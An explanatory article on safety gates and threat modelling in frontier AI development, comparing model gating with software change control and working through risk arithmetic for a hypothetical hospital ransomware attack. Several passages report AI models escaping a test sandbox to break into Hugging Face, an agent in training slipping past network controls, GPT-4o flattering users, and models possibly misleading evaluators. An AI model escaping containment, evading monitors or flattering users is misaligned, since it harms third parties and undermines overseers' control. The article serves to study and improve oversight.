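# Safety gates and threat modelling in frontier model development

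## What are the stages of frontier model development, and what is a safety gate?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind take many months to make one. The model begins as a plan, then becomes a file of numbers that can continue a text, a program that can operate a computer, a tool for the company's own staff, and finally a product. A safety gate is a decision point in this process where development or use may proceed only if the model and its safeguards meet a stated safety condition.

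The first safety gates mostly came before release, which made sense while a model could do little harm until the public had it. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, finds in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

### From plan to product

At the planning stage, a team chooses the model's size, its training data and the amount of computation, and trains small models with the same recipe to predict how the large one will perform. Only research staff can use these small models, which are usually much weaker than products already on sale, so little direct harm is possible at this stage. A thief could steal methods and code, but there is not yet a dangerous system to steal.

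Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the model called checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains the model's weights at that moment, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the right access can copy them. The model has not yet learned to refuse anything. It also does very little unless somebody prompts it, so the danger at this point comes mainly from people, either an intruder who steals the weights or an employee who passes them on.

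In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer sets the model tasks, often with tools such as a search engine or a command line, and rewards success. Because the model takes actions at this stage, it can cause harm without a malicious person involved. OpenAI gives three reasons for keeping tight controls on research, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news account of the company's safety policy. First, the models have not finished the safety training and reviews required for release. Second, researchers sometimes run them in larger configurations than any customer would, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, training involves huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually.

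Testing overlaps with training, since evaluators can examine a checkpoint before the run ends. They often want to learn the worst an attacker could get out of the model, so they may use a "helpful-only" version without the public product's guardrails. The test environment can therefore hold a more dangerous model than customers will ever see. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped such an environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the episode to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and lands on people who were never passengers (Transformer, *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*).

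Internal deployment begins when the developer's staff or systems use the model for practical work. At OpenAI, 日本時事新聞 reports, a model at this stage can access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. It could leak secrets or damage the research itself, because models now write much of the code that goes into their successors. Anthropic says its model Claude writes over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer. Without breaking into any system, a model could mislead the people responsible for judging the next model by altering a few figures or hiding an inconvenient result.

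At release, the developer makes the model available outside the company, either through a service or by publishing the weights. Many more people then use the model, and some of them try to make it do harm. A developer that runs a service can still monitor, restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall weights once they are published.

The developer then updates the model by adding tools, letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or producing a smaller model that imitates it. A model that was safe enough as a chat assistant in spring may be running unattended on customers' computers by autumn. In practice, the stages can also overlap, since a company can go on training a model that its staff already use.

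### Three kinds of analysis

Three kinds of work help people decide whether a model may move to the next stage. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a particular harm could happen, through whom or what, and where someone could stop it. A risk assessment is a judgement of how likely and severe a model's harms are, given its safeguards. Impact analysis is the study of who a model or a change to it would affect, in what way and how much.

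One model illustrates the difference. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI released a model for finding and exploiting security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. According to OpenAI, the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on which most servers run.

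An analyst building a threat model for this release might start with a criminal who steals a vetted customer's login, obtains an exploit for an unpatched server, uses it to enter a hospital's network and locks the patient records. The analyst would then identify where the attack could be stopped: customer vetting, the login, a filter on requests, or a patch on the hospital's server. For the risk assessment, someone has to judge how often an attacker would get past all of these safeguards and how many people a successful attack would harm.

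Impact analysis covers more people, including some who are never attacked. OpenAI sent 304 critical findings, with proposed patches, to the maintainers of Linux, who now have to check them and ship the fixes. Hospitals that update their machines slowly will stay exposed for longer than banks that update within days. These effects are real but may not affect the decision at a safety gate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, counts harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Overworking a few hundred programmers is well below that threshold, and OpenAI deals with smaller harms elsewhere in its safety work.

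Developers do not use these terms consistently, and "risk assessment" often refers to the whole process. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a risk assessment process that may run throughout a model's life. One step in it is risk modelling, in which staff estimate the severity and probability of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI.

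### The parts of a gate

A working gate needs a trigger, required evidence, a standard, someone who decides, and a consequence if the decision is no. The *Preparedness Framework* has all five. It is a frontier safety framework, meaning a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to a developer's safeguards and decisions.

OpenAI's rules apply to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability whose risks the company has not already addressed. This includes every frontier model meant for outside users and any update with unexpectedly large capability gains. It also includes significant agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that only staff will use, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. In doubtful cases, the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company, decides whether the rules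 apply.

The evidence comes in two documents. A Capabilities Report contains the results of automated tests, and staff decide in advance which scores would suggest a dangerous level of capability. The advisory group can ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model. A Safeguards Report sets out how the particular deployment could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each possibility, evidence of how well they work, and an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the Safeguards Report as a 2025 addition; the company had previously focused mainly on measuring what the model could do.

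OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It does not define the phrase numerically, so deciding whether safeguards meet the standard depends largely on judgement. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

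The advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The final decision therefore rests with executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

In most cases, a failed review should lead to a delay or a changed plan rather than the end of the model. The advisory group can call for further tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower deployment that would reduce the risk enough. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

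Under continuous monitoring, work carries on until something raises an alarm, rather than waiting for approval as it does at a gate. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a monitoring system that tracks every research job that runs a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to reach the decision, which can be longer. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the job only after two and a half hours.

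The two instruments work together, though. After that alarm, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. Monitoring also produces evidence for later decisions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that staff count signs of misbehaviour across the steps of RL training and use the counts when they decide whether a run should continue.

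### High and Critical capability

Most gates depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the making of a biological threat without human help |
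| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, by 2024 standards | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

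A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

A model's capability level determines when its safeguards must be in place. A model at the High level must have sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical level must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A gate at release can address the risk if the main danger is a malicious customer, but it comes too late if the model could cause a catastrophe from inside the company, through theft, a rogue employee or its own actions.

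Some requirements for High models apply before release. OpenAI requires tighter security for these models during development, and a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For Critical models, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model for this provision to cover, and it expected to update the framework again before it had one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because a model, Astra, had come close to the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that level. GPT-6 Cyber, the model in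 the Linux example, has the same rating. A Critical rating evidently still allows release under different conditions, which for GPT-6 Cyber include a short list of approved customers.

### How the frameworks developed, and OpenAI's scheme of 2026

Safety frameworks of this kind date from 2023. Before that year's AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft. The board approved the deployment of models above a certain capability, beginning with GPT-4, but did not deal with earlier choices such as whether to train a model. Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September. In October the British government issued a list of processes for frontier AI safety, including "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what a developer will do at each level of risk. OpenAI's first framework,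 the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, followed in December. A note in it defines deployment as releasing a technology for external impact and development as the activities that enhance the technology. A company's own everyday use of its model does not clearly fit either definition. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds. Before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) affirmed that it would keep its promises from the earlier summits.

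OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. The company uses four layers of protection at every stage. 日本時事新聞 lists them as alignment (training the model to behave as its developer intends), security and isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with human response. How much the company relies on each layer changes from stage to stage.

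In the research stage, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a network barrier cuts off the whole cluster. Models work in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with few privileges. The sandboxes run inside virtual machines, which further separate the work from the underlying computer. OpenAI keeps testing this isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

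Internal deployment takes the model out of that enclosure, so the review beforehand has to establish whether the model's behaviour deserves more trust. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests for failures such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past work from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how the new model would behave. It also tests how easily a monitor can detect misconduct from the model's reasoning and actions. A model is easier to supervise if it writes down its intention to cheat. Once staff have the model, OpenAI runs the same classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) as in the public product and monitors all use, especially for confidential data leaving the company.

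Before external deployment, OpenAI runs further alignment and safety tests and automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review the alerts from internal use. After release, OpenAI relies more on investigation, because investigators can gather evidence across several accounts and find misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

As written, this arrangement is stricter than the 2023 deployment board, and OpenAI says it has slowed releases and led the company to hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. However, decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so it is unclear how often they are. Pretraining, RL training and testing also all fall within the research stage, so reviews between stages leave no gate at the start of a training run or between pretraining and RL. OpenAI had proposed a gate for part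 of this gap in September. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case (an argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough), before it continues any frontier RL run.

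## How does gating a model differ from gating a software change?

Software companies were using gates long before anyone trained a frontier model. Under a practice called change control, someone other than the author usually has to approve new code before it goes live. AI developers can use parts of this method, but it works best when changes are small, readable and easy to undo, and a training run is none of these.

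### How engineers approve a change

Suppose a programmer at an online shop changes how the site calculates delivery charges. Version-control software shows a colleague only the lines that changed, perhaps a dozen, and the colleague approves them or sends them back. Automated tests then run the new version on inputs with known answers. If delivering a two-kilogram parcel to Leeds should cost £4.50 and the program returns £45, the test fails and blocks the change.

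The shop then tries the new version on a small share of its customers, which engineers call a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If the company sends only 5% of its traffic to that version, the overall failure rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%. The rest of the traffic still goes to the old version, so engineers can compare the two and stop the release if the new one does noticeably worse.

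Undoing the release is also simple. The old version still exists, and the operator can reroute users to it until somebody fixes the fault, as *Canary Release* explains.

None of this requires perfect tests. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, writes that Google's reliability engineers assume any new version may contain bugs because they have seen so many outages after releases. They can accept that risk because a mistake affects few people and does not last long. Google also advises engineers to keep each change small and self-contained, so that it is easier to reverse, and to make builds reproducible, so that the same source code always produces the same program.

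### Threat modelling at the design stage

Review and testing catch mistakes in existing code. Threat modelling can start earlier, during design, and it deals with people who will try to abuse the system. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends a meeting of at least two hours with developers, testers, security staff and product owners. Before looking for threats, the participants list what needs protecting and diagram how data moves through the system. They also mark the trust boundaries, where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network.

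Microsoft uses six categories to help with the search, and their initials spell STRIDE. The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats*, and the examples involve an imaginary hospital website where patients download their test results.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Using somebody else's identity | An intruder logs in with a patient's stolen password |
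| Tampering | Changing data without permission | An intruder alters a result in the database |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | A doctor denies opening a file, and the hospital kept no log |
| Information disclosure | Exposing information to people who should not have it | A patient reads a stranger's results |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable to its proper users | An attacker floods the site with requests until it stops responding |
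| Elevation of privilege | Gaining more access than the rules allow | A patient's account obtains an administrator's powers |

Microsoft staff used to ask engineers to brainstorm threats, and found that brainstorming went better when it was structured around categories of threats. The categories do not cover everything, and Microsoft warns that they are no substitute for thinking like an attacker.

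By Microsoft's standard, a well-written threat states who attacks, what must already be true, what the attacker does and what harm follows. The hospital's team might write that any patient with an account can read other patients' results, because the website checks that visitors have logged in but not whose results they are requesting. A patient who changes the number at the end of the web address from 5017 to 5018 sees a stranger's HIV test result, and could copy every result in the system with a short script.

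The team can fix this by making the server check that a file belongs to the logged-in patient before sending it. It can then turn the concern raised in the meeting into a test that logs in as one patient, requests another's file and passes only if the server refuses. From then on, the test runs against every new version, which must pass before release, and a programmer who accidentally deletes the check will find out within minutes.

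### Do approval boards make changes safer?

Many companies add another gate for important changes by requiring approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, whose members do not work on the code. The best-known research on whether this helps comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a programme that surveys people who build and run software and now belongs to Google Cloud. The question matters for AI because a frontier developer's safety committee looks a lot like one of these boards.

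DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people about their organisations and sorted them into low, medium, high and elite performers using four measures: how often they released software, how long a change took to go live, how often changes caused failures, and how quickly they restored service. Respondents whose organisations required formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those with a clear approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches less often, which results in more failures. It recommended review by colleagues, backed by automated tests.

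The 2.6 figure is weaker than it looks because two of the four measures reward speed. Waiting for a board takes time, so an organisation with a board would tend to score worse even if the board did its job well. The finding about failures matters more for safety, but its data are coarse. DORA's *Survey Questions* shows that respondents estimated their own failure rate by picking a band. The lowest band ran from 0% to 15%, so the answer would have stayed the same if a board had cut failures from 12% to 3%.

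The survey also covered only one point in time. DORA notes that companies often add approvals after a run of failures, so the failures may have led to the boards. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, so they mostly reached organisations that already knew about DevOps, an approach that brings the building and running of software closer together.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had better data, since it could collect records from the firms it regulates. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* covers more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. About 1.6% of them caused an incident, which is well within DORA's lowest band. Among changes that firms classed as major, 3.8% did, even though these generally received more scrutiny. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some boards rejected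 none that year.

The boards may still have been useful. Major changes are harder, and nobody knows how many would have failed without a board. Staff may also prepare more carefully when they know they will face one. The FCA found that firms with governance arrangements more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents, and it considered peer review prone to human error. Still, a board that never rejects a change should concern anyone who relies on it, including people at AI companies.

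DORA's alternative depends on small changes and good tests, so its work doesn't show that AI developers should drop their safety committees. Harvey (2025) reports in *DORA 2025* that when programmers began to use AI, they delivered more software but often made it less stable. According to Google Cloud (2025), without strong automated tests, version control and fast feedback, more changes bring more instability. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and keeps a role for boards in weighing business risk against getting to market quickly.

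Firms at the FCA's workshops blamed the failure rate of major changes on their complexity and the difficulty of breaking them into smaller pieces. A training run is a major change that is likewise complex and hard to break up.

### An update that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and had to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it prepared such updates. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, combined them in one model and evaluated the result. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

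OpenAI's process had counterparts to most of the steps in ordinary change control. Automated evaluations generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new model, much as in a canary release, and seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new version, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the good test results, and decided to release the model.

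OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

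OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or the users' own interests. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

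OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to judge its trial releases. People sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them, so the same bias could affect both the training and the check on it. In Google's canary example, engineers see the fault because the broken version produces more errors, but the fault in OpenAI's model may well have improved its ratings.

Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good post-mortem of a software outage. The comparison seems fair, except that engineers investigating an outage can often find the faulty line of code, while OpenAI could only list changes that might have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trials looked good.

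### Where the comparison breaks down

Reviewers can read the instructions for a training run, and a new reward signal may take only a few lines of code, but they cannot read how the run has changed the model's behaviour. The run produces billions of new weights, and comparing them with the old ones does not show which habits are new. A reviewer could have approved every line of the thumbs-up reward without realising that it would help make the model flatter users. The nearest substitute is to give both versions of the model the same tasks and compare what they do, as OpenAI does when it replays old Codex work before internal deployment. This can reveal differences only on the chosen tasks.

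Testing a model is also harder because there is no full specification to test against. The programmer at the shop knows what delivery to Leeds should cost, but nobody can write down the right answer to everything people might ask a chatbot. OpenAI's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no launch test for it.

A passed test also proves less about a model than about ordinary software. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* explains that a generative model can produce different outputs from the same input, so engineers have to consider both likely behaviour and rare outcomes that do great damage.

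Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million, at random. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations with it have about a 1% chance of seeing that answer. They would need about three million conversations for a 95% chance. If 500 million people each had one conversation a week, the dangerous answer would appear about 500 times a week. This calculation assumes that testers talk to the model as the public does, which is probably untrue. Microsoft advises teams to prioritize severe risks however unlikely they seem, and to use likelihood to decide how to respond.

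The STRIDE categories cover security breaches, so they miss some of these failures. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, involved no impostor, leak or broken permission. Microsoft now tells teams to consider accidents too, such as a user trusting a wrong answer or relying on a system for something its designers never intended. Attacks also differ, because a model may read a sentence in a document as an instruction and act on it, whereas a conventional program normally treats the document as data.

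Microsoft overstates the contrast between models and ordinary software in places. It claims that traditional threat modelling assumes engineers can remove risks completely, but in its own guide to secure design it tells them to expect some controls to fail and to build several layers. Google does not expect tests to cover every situation either. Ordinary software often surprises its developers, but they can usually correct the faulty part and leave the rest alone.

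Training doesn't separate changes the way software development can. One run can change many abilities at once, and practice that makes a model better at programming may also make it better at finding security flaws. Even adjustments that engineers have tested individually can combine badly, as they did in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI withdrew the whole update. To keep the useful parts, it would have had to train and test another version.

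A canary release limits harm by limiting the number of users. That makes sense for the delivery calculator, because code waiting for approval normally does nothing. A model can act during training and testing, before it has any users, and no customer was involved when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Malicious components that do damage while engineers are building a program are a rough parallel in software, and Microsoft lists the integrity of the development environment among the things to protect. But an attacker plants those components, whereas a model may cause harm without an attacker.

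Rollback worked for GPT-4o because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers. The company could stop the model from giving more advice, though it could not undo anything people had already done on its advice. A developer cannot roll back a model this way once its weights have been stolen or published.

Leaked model weights cannot be recalled, a problem security engineers know from other data leaks. A hospital can restart a crashed website, but it cannot undo the leak of a patient's test result. Stolen weights fall into the same STRIDE category, information disclosure, but the thief also gains a working tool. A canary release, which goes to a few users first, does little to contain published weights, because one early recipient can copy them for everyone else.

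### The parts that are still ordinary software

A good deal of conventional software sits between a model and its users. It includes the text of the system prompt, filters that block certain requests, settings that determine which tools the model can use, and serving code that passes messages back and forth. Engineers can compare the old and new versions of these parts, ask a colleague to review the changes, release them gradually and reverse them quickly. OpenAI made a change of this kind in its late-night repair to GPT-4o, before it began to restore the old model.

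Ordinary change control can also fail when somebody bypasses it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one got round it. The company reversed the change and promised further checks on employees who modify the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began to publish Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on each change.

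A colleague who saw the new instruction would probably have recognised the problem without an experiment. Engineers have long had a rule for such cases, called segregation of duties, which says that nobody can both write a change and deploy it alone. DORA also supports this rule, but recommends applying it through review by colleagues instead of boards. Such a rule needs technical enforcement, because otherwise a person with enough access can skip the review.

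xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). These explanations come from xAI itself, and an unauthorised change is less embarrassing for a company than an approved one.

Developers can also move some of the safety work into this ordinary software. If the hospital replaced its download page with an AI assistant that looks up test results, it could rely on the model to refuse requests for other people's files, but it would have to test thousands of phrasings and could never be quite sure that the model would always refuse. If the server instead let the assistant open only the logged-in patient's files, the old test would still work, whatever the patient typed. Microsoft recommends restricting a model's access this way, and requiring human approval for high-risk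 or irreversible actions, because the model may misunderstand what people want.

The same approach helps during training, because engineers can review and test network controls much as they do other software. These controls include the ones that an OpenAI agent got past in September 2026.

A prompt is easy to read, but its effect on the model still needs testing. Some filters are themselves trained models, so retraining one raises the same difficulties as retraining the main model, on a smaller scale. A single line of configuration can give a model a powerful new tool, so even a short change may need a new risk assessment. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and permissions.

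Practice by practice, the comparison comes out as follows.

| Practice | What carries over | What developers must adapt | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the difference | Review of prompts, permissions, serving code and training code | Run the old and new models on the same tasks | Reading new behaviour directly from the weights |
| Peer review | A second person approves each change to the surrounding software | Let expert testers block a launch even when the numbers look good | Approving a model by inspecting its training code alone |
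| Automated tests | Tests of fixed rules, such as who may open a file | Repeat trials and report how often a behaviour occurs | Treating a pass as proof that a rare behaviour is absent |
| Small changes | Separate edits to prompts, permissions and serving code | Test the combined model as well as each adjustment | Removing one bad trait and leaving everything else untouched |
| Canary release | Gradual release of a product that the developer runs | Measure the harm itself as well as user approval | Containing harm during training, or after publication of the weights |
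| Rollback | Restoring an earlier prompt or an earlier hosted model | Keep the old model ready and monitor the new one closely | Recalling stolen or published weights |
| Threat modelling | Listing assets, attackers and trust boundaries | Include accidents and the model's own actions | Relying on the STRIDE categories alone |
| Outside approval | Extra scrutiny for high-risk changes | Review decisions that nobody can split into small, reversible steps | Using DORA's findings as a reason to abolish safety committees |

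## How does a threat model tell a gate what to check?

A dangerous capability does harm only if someone or something uses it, and an attacker usually has to succeed at several other steps as well. Developers can use a threat model of these steps to decide which abilities to test, how strong a safeguard must be and when to check both.

### Building a threat model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two approaches to threat modelling. Some analysts start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and ask how a model might help to cause it. Others start with something a model can do and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum favours combining the two. It reserves frontier safety frameworks for harms that are severe, credible, and either rapid or irreversible, and that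 the model makes more likely than existing tools such as search engines do.

Suppose the harm is that a hospital cannot treat patients for several days because criminals have shut down its computers and demanded a ransom. The steps below are deliberately general, and all the figures are invented.

The actor here is a group of outsiders. The analyst would need separate threat models for an insider at the AI company and for the model acting without anyone's instruction, because each starts with different access. The outsiders have to complete four steps. The percentage for each step is the share of groups reaching it that get through.

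| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the hospital's network | 20% | 20% |
| Find the systems that patient care depends on | 50% | 50% |
| Take control of those systems | 2% | 6% |
| Keep them out of action for several days | 50% | 50% |
| Whole attack (the four steps multiplied together) | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Of every 100 groups that reach the third step, 98 fail there, so it is the bottleneck. A model that made the second step certain would only double the overall success rate, since half the groups already manage it, while one that made the third step certain would raise the rate fiftyfold. Evaluators should therefore put most of their effort into testing whether the model helps people take control of such systems, even if it also writes impressive phishing emails.

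They could build a copy of a hospital network and compare how often people as skilled as the criminals succeed with and without the model. Based on the threat model, they could also add a filter that blocks requests for this kind of help, and check that safeguard by having skilled testers try to get past it. A general quiz on computer security would be cheaper to run, but a high score would be little evidence about the third step.

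Researchers have also looked for bottlenecks in real attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who drew on more than 12,000 incidents, asked experts which steps took up at least 10% of an attack's resources, and then measured how much AI reduced the resources those steps needed. Measuring resources can reveal a bottleneck that success rates miss, such as a step that nearly always works but needs a year of expert labour.

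### From the steps to an annual figure

Suppose 200 groups a year attempt the hospital attack. At a success rate of 0.1%, they succeed 0.2 times a year, or once every five years on average. Once the model is available, more groups may think the attack is worth trying. If attempts rise by half, to 300, and the success rate rises to 0.3%, there are 0.9 successful attacks a year. The risk is 4.5 times as high because there are 1.5 times as many attempts and each is three times as likely to work. If a successful attack does £50 million of damage, the expected damage rises from £10 million to £45 million a year.

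Each safeguard lowers a particular term in this calculation.

| Safeguard | Term it lowers | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 300 × 0.3% = 0.9 attacks |
| Customer vetting that deters the 100 extra attempts, but nobody else | Number of attempts | 200 × 0.3% = 0.6 attacks |
| A filter that denies the model's help in nine attempts out of ten | Chance of success | 300 × 0.12% = 0.36 attacks |
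| Vetting and the filter together | Both of these terms | 200 × 0.12% = 0.24 attacks |
| Hospital backups that halve the damage | Damage per attack | 0.9 attacks at £25 million each |

The 0.12% is an average. Nine in ten attempts go back to the old success rate of 0.1%, and the remaining one in ten still has a 0.3% chance of success. With both vetting and the filter, the risk is still slightly above the original 0.2, and we can't determine from the arithmetic alone whether that is acceptable.

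Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that developers settle this in advance by setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk they commit not to exceed. They argue that regulators would ideally set this tolerance, as they do in aviation. The developer then pairs a threshold for the model's ability with a threshold for the safeguard.

If the tolerance in the hospital example were 0.4 successful attacks a year, and tests showed that the model raised success at the third step to 6%, the filter would have to deny help in at least five out of six attempts. If the model raised success at that step only to 4%, two out of three would be enough. Once the developer has set the tolerance and measured the model's ability, it can calculate how strong the safeguard must be. Campos and colleagues would put development on hold if the developer could not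 make the safeguard that strong.

The answer also depends on what the developer compares its model with. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with no filter, and attacks have risen to 0.9 a year. A second such model might add almost nothing to today's risk, but the total would still be 4.5 times what it was before either release. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing each model with the current situation can let risk rise gradually. A fixed historical baseline prevents that, though it may hold back a careful developer while others use weaker safeguards.

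In practice, nobody would know the inputs this exactly. The analysts might believe only that there would be 220 to 500 attempts a year, with a success rate of 0.12% to 0.8%. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.26 successful attacks a year, and multiplying the high ones gives 4, about fifteen times as many. The model would meet the tolerance of 0.4 without any filter if the low figures were right, but if the high ones were right, even a perfect filter would not be enough, because 500 attempts at the old success rate produce 0.5 successful attacks.

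Both extremes are unlikely, since two inputs would have to be at the ends of their ranges at once. Analysts account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values and repeats the process thousands of times. The results show how often the risk exceeds the tolerance, and can also show where more evidence would help most. Here the high estimate for the success rate is nearly seven times the low one, while for attempts it is little more than twice, so a better test of the third step would help more than a better count of criminals.

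### Describing the attacker

The description "a criminal group" is too vague to design a test around. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time.

Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found little consistency. Magic, a small AI company, worries about a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining either term. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe the attackers in their policies.

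How a threat model describes the attacker can determine whether a model passes a test. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of completing an attack step on each independent try. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 14% in five tries and 95% in 100, so an evaluator might call it safe if the test allows five tries but dangerous if it allows 100. The right number depends on the attacker's time and money, and on whether a failed try would alert the victim. Zhang wants developers to write down these assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register the plan for a trial. Otherwise, a developer could wait for the results and then choose an attacker weak enough for the model to pass.

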